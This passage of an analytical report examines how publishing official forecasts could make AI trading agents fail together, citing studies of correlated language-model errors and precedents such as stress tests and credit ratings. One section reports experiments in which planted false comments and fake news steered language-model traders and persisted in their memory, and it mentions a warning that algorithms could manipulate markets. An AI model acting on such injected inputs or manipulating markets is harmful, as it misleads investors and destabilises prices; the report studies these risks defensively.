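An inaccurate forecast leads every agent that follows it into the same error. The same could happen if someone forged the forecast or fed the forecaster false data, and even a correct forecast could do damage if all the agents traded on it at the same moment. AI agents can also fail together without a forecast, because many of them run on the same models and read the same data. The harm from publishing a forecast therefore depends on how alike the agents already are.

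### A common error in the forecast

As in Morris and Shin's model, unrelated errors mostly cancel out in the average of many agents' estimates, but correlated errors cancel much less. The effective number of independent forecasters is the number of agents with unrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

N is the number of agents, and c is the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of N unrelated errors has 1/N of the variance of a single error. With a correlation of c, that fraction rises to (1 + (N − 1)c) / N, and the effective number of independent agents is 1 divided by that fraction. With 1,000 agents and a c of 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2. Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed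 1/c, which is 2 in this example.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how correlated forecasters' errors were in markets where ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy answering alone 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 20 or 40 copies did no better than those with ten. If the copies' errors were unrelated, a majority vote of ten would be right about 90% of the time.

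Mixing models reduced the correlation somewhat. Across four small models, it averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those averages, ten agents would be equivalent to 1.4 independent agents if they were all copies of one model, and 2.2 if they were all different models. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

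Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to a late stage of training in which developers train a model to give answers people prefer. They compared two models before and after this stage. In the larger one, the correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75, but accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the errors may be more alike than they would be in price forecasts.

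Trading decisions give a similar figure. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) showed seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining parts were so correlated that averaging any number of models would leave about half the variance of a single one, which implies an effective number of about 2. More capable models were more alike, though this link is tentative with only seven models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. These results are compatible with a benefit from mixing models, because the study compared different models with one another and did not test copies of one model.

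These correlations are also the best reply to the worry about common error. If agents already share most of their errors, a published forecast has less diversity to destroy. Suppose that the forecast's typical error is 1, the same as a single agent's, and unrelated to the agents' errors. The typical error of 1,000 agents' average is then:

| Correlation of agents' errors (c) | Effective number | No forecast | Agents give the forecast half the weight | All agents adopt the forecast |
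| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

This mediocre forecast would make the average of independent agents much less accurate, but it would improve the average of highly correlated agents if they combined it with their own estimates. If all the agents adopted the forecast outright, it would help only if it were more accurate than their average, not just more accurate than a single agent. Its typical error would have to be about a thirtieth of a single agent's if the agents were independent, but only 16% smaller than a single agent's if c were 0.7.

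The result also depends on where the forecast comes from. Suppose a public AI model's errors had a correlation of 0.7 with the agents' errors, the same as the agents' errors have with one another. Giving its forecast half the weight would then raise the typical error from 0.84 to 0.88, because the public model would be like one more agent, but with as much influence as all the others combined.

Ross and colleagues also ran a market in which an accurate shared estimate helped. An asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, while the others were copies of a language model that was given a roughly correct estimate of the value. Prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. When only language models traded, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending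 on the model. The estimate was part of the agents' market data, not an official forecast, so the experiment doesn't show how much a trusted source would have added.

### A forged or manipulated forecast

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly after the news agency and the White House denied the report. Traders had reason to sell if they trusted the source or merely expected others to trust it. A forged central bank projection could work in the same way.

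In November 2026, Barr warned about flaws that AI models share and about manipulated inputs, which could disrupt markets more broadly, according to EconoTimes. Reuters reported that he also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, so AI agents could carry out manipulation as well as be misled by it.

Ross and colleagues tested the effect of false information by adding eight comments to what every language model read in each round. When the comments were mixed, the models still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When all eight claimed that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high, the models made the price less accurate. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

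With mixed comments, every order moved the price in the right direction. With false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. The agents could see the correct estimate throughout, so a manipulator might only need to discredit an official forecast without replacing it. However, Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and the comments told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the agents may partly have been following an instruction.

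Altered or fake news can also mislead single agents, according to studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. In one, altered headlines on a single day reduced agents' annual returns by 3.7 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7. In another, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision and 27% changed the trade. The survey also notes that agents store beliefs in memory, where they can influence later orders. So even if a denial ended a panic among people in minutes, some agents might keep trading on the false report for days. Finding every later decision that a corrupted input affected is still an open problem.

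A common reply is that manipulation is expensive and attracts opponents. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market in which one rich trader with a fixed, wrong valuation faced 100 well-informed ones. All were simple programs, not language models. The rich trader needed about 40% of the market's money to cause a meaningful error, and the well-informed traders profited from correcting the price. A mathematical version of the model gives a simple rule:

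price error = manipulator's share of the money × error in the manipulator's valuation

A trader with 40% of the money who values a contract 10 cents too high would therefore raise its price by 4 cents.

Smart and colleagues modeled herding by having the other traders base part of their valuation on the market price. Small or moderate weights on the price barely slowed the market's recovery, but very large weights slowed it and made prices swing back and forth.

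The reply is weaker against forgery, because a forger can influence how other people invest their money. If agents with 80% of the money adopted a forged forecast that was 10 cents too high, the same rule implies that the price would be 8 cents too high, and the forger would have spent almost nothing. The remaining traders would have a chance to profit by correcting the price, but only 20% of the money to do it with. This example extends the rule beyond what Smart and colleagues tested.

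Manipulators could also buy influence over a forecast. Smart and colleagues mention a $45 million bet in 2024 that temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds of winning the US election on the prediction market Polymarket. If a public AI model used those odds as data, a large enough bet could change its forecast too, and agents that never looked at Polymarket would receive the error from a source they trusted.

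### Acting on a correct forecast at the same moment

Agents can fail together even if nobody makes a forecasting error. Suppose a regulator correctly forecasts that a share will lose 2% of its value over the next month. If all the agents that follow the forecast sell within a minute, they may find too few buyers, and the price could fall by much more than 2%. Other agents might be programmed to sell after a loss, which would lower the price further.

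No experiment has tested whether a published forecast can make agents fail together, but *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a market in which AI advisers sell at the same time. Each simulated client has an agent that runs on a language model from one of a few companies. The agent forms a view of 20 US shares and adjusts the client's portfolio when they talk, which is more likely after a large market move. It also checks the portfolio's risk every day and trades immediately if necessary. Half of the agents hold fewer shares when recent prices have been volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. Sales push prices down in proportion to the square root of their size, so four times as much selling has about twice the effect.

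The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, so the results depend on how well Kohli set the model's parameters. Some came from data and others did not:

| Parameter | Main value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share returns before the agents' effect | 8,312 trading days | Real returns from 1990 to 2022 |
| Largest AI provider's share of agents | 80.5% | Use of AI chatbots in September 2026 |
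| Part of the models' views that is common to all providers | 48% | Experiment by Ross and colleagues |
| Part of an agent's view that is specific to its client | 40% | Assumption, varied in other runs |
| Share of the market that AI agents manage | 5% | Scenario, varied from 1% to 15% |

Combining the figures for providers and views gives a correlation of about 0.49 between two agents' views. By the effective-number formula, the agents' views are as varied as those of about two independent investors, no matter how many clients there are.

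Kohli measured extreme selling as the five-day fall in the share index that the agents cause or exceed 1% of the time. This fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. Greater concentration of AI providers did not increase extreme selling. Agents with similar views crowded into and out of the same shares, but they mostly moved money between shares rather than out of the market. Market-wide selling came from the automation: risk rules reacted to the same volatility, cuts all took effect at once, and clients all talked to their agents after a large move. The AI agents caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as a conventional automated adviser with identical views that reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

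Kohli then tested ways to reduce the selling, with agents managing 5% of the market. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Change to the market | Effect on extreme selling |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equally popular AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Views that depend more on the client (80% instead of 40%) | +6% (±3) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Agents' trading limited to 10% of daily volume once it passes 20% | −35% (±4) |
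| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% (±6) |
| Spread trades, the trading limit and different risk settings together | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. The trading limit took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone but on only 0.7% in the combination, because the other changes had already prevented most bursts of selling. Across 14 alternative sets of assumptions, the combination reduced extreme selling by 59% to 70%.

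Varying the agents' settings worked better than spreading their trades over five days when agents sold in response to rising volatility (−65% versus −19%). Spreading the trades worked better when agents sold after losses (−34% versus a statistically insignificant −8%). Agents could therefore all believe the same forecast without selling together, as long as they acted on it differently.

Provider concentration mattered much more when false information reached the agents. Kohli made some agents too pessimistic for five days and measured how far the share index fell as a result:

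| Agents that received the false information | Fall in the index |
| --- | --- |
| All agents, with one dominant provider | 1.22% |
| All agents, with ten equal providers | 1.28% |
| Agents of a provider with 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| Agents of a provider with 40% of clients | 0.67% |
| Agents of a provider with 10% of clients | 0.19% |

A false official forecast would resemble the cases in which all agents received the information. If every provider's model accepted the forecast, ten providers would give no more protection than one. Spreading trades, varying risk settings and limiting trading would still help, since together they reduced the fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

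This comparison also limits what Kohli's main result implies about published forecasts. The agents' similar views caused little market-wide selling because they were mostly about which shares to prefer. A recession forecast would give agents a reason to sell all their shares at once, so a shared view could then cause market-wide selling.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the agents deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so the market fell slightly less than it did without them. The danger seems greatest in fast crashes, when a forecaster would also have little time to issue a correction.

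These numbers are illustrations, not predictions, because data on trading by AI advisers barely exist yet and nobody knows how many advisers will use the risk rules that cause most of the selling in the model. The model also leaves out bonds, smaller companies' shares and professional traders who anticipate the agents' sales. They could steady the market by buying from the agents, or make the fall worse by selling ahead of them. The ranking of the remedies is more credible than the exact size of any effect, because Kohli compared the remedies in otherwise identical simulated markets.

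### What publishing a forecast would change

Many of these failures can happen without a published forecast, so withholding one wouldn't prevent them. Copies of one AI model already share errors, and the agents in Kohli's model sell together even though nobody publishes a forecast. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen found that using several AI providers may not prevent simultaneous breakdowns either, because the providers often share infrastructure and data (reported in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026).

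An authoritative forecast would make some existing risks worse. Forgers can already imitate a trusted news agency, but a forecast that most agents follow would be a more valuable target. If agents' risk rules used an official volatility forecast, an increase in that forecast could trigger sales that were larger or closer together than they would otherwise have been. If the forecaster were a public AI model trained on the same text as the agents, its authority would reinforce the mistakes they share.

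A forecast would create narrower failures. If it was wrong, agents that had previously made independent errors could all make the same one. Even if it was right, releasing it on a schedule would give all agents a reason to trade at the same moment.

Publishing is therefore riskiest where agents' errors are still largely independent, and most useful where agents already make the same mistakes and the forecaster doesn't. Before publishing, a regulator could find out which case applies by collecting the agents' forecasts for a trial period, calculating the correlation of their errors, and checking whether its own unpublished forecasts missed in the same direction.

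## What happened when official forecasts and models became common references

Finance has relied on official forecasts and models for decades, so the laboratory results can be checked against real institutions. The users were people and firms, not AI agents, and some were freer than others to ignore these forecasts and models. A professional forecaster may ignore a central bank's inflation projection, but a bank can lower its capital requirement by fitting its business to the regulator's stress-test model. Before 2008, many banks and insurers had to hold more capital when a rating agency downgraded bonds they held, even if they thought the agency was wrong.

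### Central bank projections

Jain and Sutherland (2020), in *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?*, studied 23 economies from 1990 to 2017. They recorded which projections each central bank published every quarter. They then estimated how publishing each type affected private forecasters' disagreement and the error of their average forecast, controlling for economic volatility, worldwide events and lasting differences between countries.

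The table shows the estimated effects on forecasts of the interest rate on three-month government bills, converted to percentages:

| Projection published | Disagreement, 3 months ahead | Error, 3 months ahead | Disagreement, 12 months ahead | Error, 12 months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation | −18% | −24% | −17% | −25% |
| Unemployment | +16% | +57% | +12% | +58% |
| Interest rate | +23% | −1% | +21% | −12% |

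Better interest-rate forecasts were associated with inflation projections, not with projections of the interest rate itself. Three of the four reductions in the first row are significant at the 5% level, and the fourth only at the 10% level. Inflation projections had less effect on forecasts of the economy. Disagreement about next year's growth fell by about 10%, and disagreement about inflation fell by a similar amount, but the inflation estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

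Jain and Sutherland suggest that forecasters use the central bank's inflation projection mainly to work out what the bank will do next. If so, part of the projection's influence comes from the bank's power to set interest rates.

Interest-rate projections appeared to increase disagreement, but the evidence is weak because the effect is significant only at the 10% level and only five of the central banks published such projections. Jain and Sutherland offer several possible reasons for this apparent increase, including past inaccuracy and the amount of other information central banks release at the same time.

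Central banks also chose when to start publishing, so the estimates may not measure the effect of publication alone. An unemployment projection seems unlikely to make interest-rate forecasts 57% less accurate. Banks may have published these projections when interest rates were unusually hard to predict. Because banks nearly always released inflation and growth projections together, some of the benefit in the first row may come from the growth projections.

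Other evidence suggests that official projections influence private forecasts even when they don't make those forecasts converge. Hubert, cited by Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen, found that private inflation forecasts rose and fell with official projections in Sweden, the UK, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. According to Jain and Sutherland, Hubert's results suggest that this influence did not come from how well the central banks forecast. Hubert's *The influence and policy signaling role of FOMC forecasts* found that the Federal Reserve policy committee's inflation forecasts also influenced private ones and contained information about future interest rates.

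These findings are compatible. Suppose three forecasters expect inflation of 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, and the central bank then projects 3%. If each forecaster adds 0.3 points, the projection influences all three without reducing their disagreement. If each moves halfway to 3%, their disagreement halves. In laboratory experiments, projections clearly reduced disagreement about inflation, but professional forecasters seem to treat them more as one piece of news among many. *Optimal forward guidance in monetary policy* reports systematic differences between the Federal Reserve's projections and professional forecasts of US inflation and growth, so the professionals did not simply copy the official numbers.

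In December 2021, Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection was that prices would rise by 2.6% in 2022, but they rose by more than 5%. Most private forecasters had also expected inflation to fall quickly. This shared error, however large, doesn't prove that they followed the Federal Reserve, because they had seen the same data and many had also concluded that the price rises were temporary. If they had copied the Federal Reserve, the forecasts furthest from its projection should have moved towards it soon after it was published.

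### The Federal Reserve's stress-test model

The Federal Reserve's stress test of large banks is the closest precedent for a regulator that publishes its own model. The Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession and uses its models to project each bank's revenue, losses and capital in that scenario. The results are conditional forecasts, since the Fed does not predict that the recession will happen.

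The results also help set how much capital a bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the "stress capital buffer" as the fall from the bank's starting capital ratio to its lowest projected ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio falls from 13% to 10% in the test and its dividends amount to 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. The ratios are percentages of risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily. For a bank with $1 trillion of these assets, each extra percentage point of projected losses adds $10 billion to the requirement.

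Banks have to accept this result, but they don't have to adopt the Fed's model. The largest banks must also run their own stress tests, using a scenario the Fed prescribes.

For years, the Fed described its models only in part. Its notice in the Federal Register (2019) gave two reasons why full disclosure could make banks more alike. The first is that banks could shift toward the same assets. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a recession, but the Fed's model projects a loss of only 4% on the second kind. A bank that moves $100 billion from the first kind to the second reduces its projected loss by $2 billion without becoming any safer. If all large banks do the same, a shock to the second kind of loan will hit all of them.

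The second reason is that banks might copy the Fed's model and stop developing their own risk models, creating what the notice calls a "model monoculture". Every bank would then miss the risks that the Fed's model misses, including those specific to its own business. This resembles the loss of private research in Middeldorp and Rosenkranz's experiment, but banks would have an additional reason to give up their own models, because the Fed's model sets their capital requirement.

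Neither reason applies to publishing the results alone. Before the first test in 2009, many analysts warned that publishing loss estimates for individual banks would be destabilizing. According to the 2019 notice, publication instead increased confidence in the process. The Fed therefore chose to publish some important equations, the loss rates on groups of similar loans, and the losses its models projected on portfolios of hypothetical loans, but not the complete models.

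One comment on that plan cited a historical study to argue that full disclosure had made an earlier stress test ineffective. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had fully disclosed the model it used to test them. Both companies needed a government rescue in 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) attributes the test's failure to a model that OFHEO had left unchanged for years and a scenario with too small a fall in house prices. This is evidence that a published model can become outdated, but not that the companies exploited it.

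One argument for disclosure is fairness. In a Federal Reserve (2025) statement, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called greater transparency necessary for due process. Banks could hardly challenge a requirement if they did not know how the Fed had calculated it. Another board member argued in a separate Federal Reserve (2025) statement that public comments would help the Fed improve its models. The 2025 proposal also says that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital a new line of business would require, which could help them lend more.

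Legal pressure mattered too. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024 to demand more transparency and a say in the test, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 for a proposal to publish full documentation of the models every year and invite comments on the scenarios and on important model changes, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reported. The Fed released the documentation for the 2026 models with the proposal.

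Barr, the governor who later warned about herding by AI traders, cast the only dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and buy temporary protection that would lower their losses in the test but be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. He also repeated the Fed's earlier warning about a model monoculture.

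Barr was also concerned that the comments could bias the model. If a model overestimates some losses and underestimates others, banks will object only to the overestimates, and correcting only those errors leaves the model too optimistic overall. An authoritative forecaster that let AI agents challenge its model could have the same problem if the agents' owners gained from a lower estimate of risk.

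Barr said that changes to three of the models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. According to the proposal, changes to the revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue model would use banks' own estimates, which banks would have a reason to inflate.

The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), again by a 6–1 vote. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will seek comments on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍, the averaging begins in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

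It is too early to say whether the critics were right. The 2026 test mostly used the previous year's models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The board also kept existing buffers until 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). But banks have been able to study the documentation since October 2025. If they are exploiting it, their holdings should be shifting towards the assets the models treat most favourably.

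### Credit ratings in regulation

A credit rating is a kind of published forecast, an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators made ratings much more influential by writing them into rules. Under the international Basel II standards of 2004, a bank using the standard method needed $4 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company rated A, but $8 million if the rating fell to BBB. A downgrade therefore gave every bank with such a loan a reason to sell at the same time, even if it had expected the downgrade or disagreed with it.

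The clearest evidence of forced selling comes from American insurers, which need more capital for bonds rated below investment grade. In *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2011), Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad examined bonds that had just lost their investment-grade rating. Insurers closer to their regulatory limits were more likely to sell them. All the insurers saw the same downgrades, so the news alone cannot explain the difference. The bonds that insurers were most likely to sell fell in price and later recovered, which suggests that the selling had pushed prices below what the bonds were worth.

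Insurers also exploited the ratings the way Barr expects banks to exploit the stress test. *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2015) found that insurers preferred the higher-yielding, riskier bonds within each rating category, especially insurers with tighter capital requirements.

Ratings also failed because many were wrong. The agencies had given their highest ratings to large numbers of securities backed by risky American mortgages, and downgraded many of them in 2007 and 2008. Investors who had chosen to rely on the ratings also lost money. Removing ratings from the rules could have reduced the forced selling but would not have corrected the ratings.

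In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required American federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. International bank standards kept ratings for some purposes but required banks to do their own checks. In 2009, state insurance regulators replaced one common reference with another. They stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for residential mortgage securities and hired a single firm, PIMCO, to estimate the losses. The estimates probably improved, but all insurers still depended on one outside opinion.

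### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. From 1996, international rules allowed banks, with their regulator's approval, to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against trading losses. Banks and investment firms also used VaR to limit what their traders could hold.

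These limits can turn a rise in volatility into sales. Suppose a bank's limit is $10 million, and the daily price changes of its only asset follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%. A loss on the worst day in a hundred is then at least 2.33% of the position, so the bank can hold

10 million / 0.0233 = about $429 million

If the standard deviation rises to 1.5%, the bank can hold only about $286 million and has to sell a third of its position. Twenty such banks would have to sell almost $2.9 billion between them. Their sales could push the price down and make it more volatile, which would force them to sell again.

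Unlike the stress test, VaR let banks use different models, but they could still get similar signals because the models all used recent prices. In Kohli's simulation of AI advisers, different views likewise gave little protection when risk rules reacted to the same volatility.

The best-known example is from Japan, where the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from about 0.5% in June 2003 to about 1.6% in early September, so bond prices fell sharply. Many observers called it a "VaR shock", because banks sold bonds as rising volatility pushed them towards their value-at-risk limits. Better economic news also raised yields, so this one episode doesn't show how much of the fall in prices the limits caused.

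*Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) reports that large investment banks adjusted their borrowing to keep VaR roughly in proportion to their own capital. They borrowed more when markets were calm and cut back sharply in the crisis. The paper attributes this to lenders' demands rather than regulation. If that is right, VaR could have led banks to sell at the same time even if no regulator had required it.

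After 2008, regulators made capital requirements less sensitive to recent calm in markets. They added a second VaR calculation based on a period of market stress. They later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, which reflects how bad those cases are. Neither change stops firms from using VaR for their own risk limits.

### How much of the harm came from compulsion

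The four references left users with different amounts of choice:

| Reference | What users had to do | What rewarded its use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central bank projections | Nothing | More accurate forecasts |
| Fed stress-test model | Hold the capital that the results required | Lower requirements for banks that fitted their holdings to the model |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Hold more capital after a downgrade, if the rules covered them | Higher yields on risky bonds with good ratings |
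| Value at risk | Follow it if they had chosen it for their capital calculation | Cheaper borrowing and lower capital in calm markets |

The evidence of convergence was weakest for projections, the only purely optional reference. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compulsion, because forecasters only publish numbers, whereas banks and insurers own assets they may have to sell.

The study of insurers suggests that compulsion made the selling considerably worse. An investor who thinks a downgraded bond is cheap would normally buy it, which supports the price. A capital rule can force that investor to sell, removing some of the buyers when they are most needed. The investment banks' experience shows that forced selling can also happen without a legal requirement, if lenders or a firm's own limits require it. Compulsion seems to have contributed much less to the errors in mortgage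 ratings. Those ratings also misled investors who were free to ignore them.

Barr's preferred reform would keep the stress test but stop using its results to set binding capital requirements, Banking Dive reported. The Fed would raise those requirements separately. Banks would then gain less from exploiting the model, and the Fed could change it more freely.

An owner's instructions could constrain an AI agent as much as the law does. Suppose a public AI model publishes a risk score for every bond, and no regulation requires anyone to use it. If thousands of owners tell their agents to sell any bond with a score above 7, those agents have no more freedom to disagree with the score than an insurer that has reached its capital limit. To find out whether a published forecast is optional in practice, a regulator would have to check the agents' instructions as well as its own rules.

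## Ways to publish a forecast that limit common errors

A forecaster can limit the damage from its errors by changing who receives the forecast, how many forecasters contribute to it, which conditions it states, or how quickly agents act on it. Authorities can also steady a market by other means, such as emergency lending, which might make a forecast less necessary. No known study has tested any of these designs on AI agents that receive an official forecast, and each addresses a different failure:

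| Design | Failure it addresses | Support | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling only some agents | Overreliance on a weak forecast | Theory and an experiment with people | Unfair to the others, and a leak undoes it |
| Several forecasters | Errors peculiar to one forecaster | Tests of AI forecasts | Agents may not know which one to follow |
| Conditional forecasts | Self-confirming forecasts | Theory | Agents still have to guess what others will do |
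| Random delays | Simultaneous trading | A rule for car chargers and a simulation | Slower agents may get worse prices |
| Automatic lending and trading halts | Runs and crashes | Theory | More risk-taking, and blocked trades |

### Telling only some agents

In Morris and Shin's model, publishing a weak forecast can make agents less accurate than publishing nothing. *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2008) finds that it is better to give as precise a forecast as possible to only some of the agents. The informed agents know that others haven't seen the forecast, so they rely on it less to guess what others will do and give it a weight closer to what its accuracy justifies.

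With a as the precision of the forecast, b as the precision of each private estimate and r as the weight on matching others, Cornand and Heinemann (2006) derive the best share to inform in an earlier version of the paper:

share = (a + b) / (3rb), or everyone if this is 1 or more

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which r is 0.75 and b is 8. The last three columns show the agents' mean squared error:

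| Precision of the forecast (a) | Best share to inform | Nobody informed | Everyone informed | Best share informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| 8 | 89% | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.083 |

A forecast at least twice as precise as a private estimate should always go to everyone. In the share market, where r is about 0.95, a forecast exactly as precise as a private estimate should reach only 70% of agents. Svensson's argument that official forecasts are at least as good as private ones is therefore not enough to justify giving them to everyone.

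*Reducing Overreaction to Central Banks' Disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2014) tested two methods in the laboratory, releasing information to only some participants and giving everyone ambiguous information. Both reduced overreaction, though by less than theory predicts.

Partial release of a very weak forecast reduces error too little to justify much risk of a leak. With a precision of 0.5, it lowers the error by about 0.003 compared with publishing nothing. If the forecast then leaks to everyone, and everyone knows it has leaked, the error is 0.035 higher than with no forecast. Publishing nothing would therefore be better if the risk of a leak were above about 7%. With a precision of 4, partial release lowers the error by 17%, and a leak would only return the error to its level with no forecast.

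Cornand and Heinemann expect little leaking, because an informed agent would lose a competitive advantage by sharing the forecast. An agent that did want to share it would also gain by misreporting it, so others would trust its report less than an official release. Either safeguard could fail with AI agents. Copies of an agent that one company runs for thousands of clients could share a data feed without regarding one another as competitors. Agents would also need a digital signature to recognise a real release, and that signature would let anyone verify a leaked copy.

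Cornand and Heinemann list practical ways to limit publicity, including speeches, selected newspapers, irregular release times and obscure web pages. These methods work because people miss some announcements, but software can watch for all of them constantly. Sending each agent a slightly different version of the forecast doesn't help much either, because the agents would know that the versions were similar and could still use them to predict one another. For the same reason, random variation in a public AI model's answers would not prevent overreliance on it.

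Even if partial release were enforceable, it would be unfair. With a precision of 0.5, about nine tenths of an informed agent's advantage comes at the expense of uninformed agents, because the informed agent can predict the other agents better than they can. In *Can central banks talk too much*, Cornand and Heinemann accept that central banks in democracies can't withhold their most important information from parts of the public. Choosing the recipients at random each time would spread the advantage but wouldn't stop leaks.

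### Several forecasters

Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 42% if the forecasters' errors are independent, but by only 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.7.

Forecasts from different companies' models are not necessarily independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. For example, two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always miss by the same amount.

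Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because models can choose different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because a regulator would not know in advance which model was best. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14% of them.

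Mixing models helps if some of them forecast differently from the rest. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested every permitted way of combining five forecasts from a pool of five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but its forecasts were less similar to the other models' forecasts. The sample is small and the scores are reported without margins of error, so the ranking is more informative than the exact numbers.

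Separate data may matter as much as separate models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving agents different evidence avoided herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. A central bank, a statistics office and a public AI model that all use the same inflation data might be less independent than two copies of one model with different data. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets monitor the effective number of forecasters, and an authority could do the same for the forecasters it publishes.

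Publishing several forecasts instead of one need not make the price less stable. In the six-agent market, two agents that always forecast a published value can steady the price even if they follow different forecasters, and the forecasters' errors partly cancel. However, agents that want to match one another have a reason to all follow the most popular forecaster. Publishing only the average forecast would still cancel some of the errors and would give agents a single number to use.

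Averaging forecasts can fail when more than one forecast would come true if published. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the self-confirming forecasts of 10% and 90% average to 50%, but publishing that figure would make the probability of a run about 48%. Forecasters in this situation have to agree on which outcome they are predicting before they combine their numbers.

### Conditional forecasts

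A regulator in the six-agent market could publish conditional forecasts, announcing that the price will be 60 if the agents' average forecast is 60, and 79.05 if the average is 80. Both statements are true whatever the agents do, so the regulator can't make a wrong conditional forecast look right by persuading agents to believe it.

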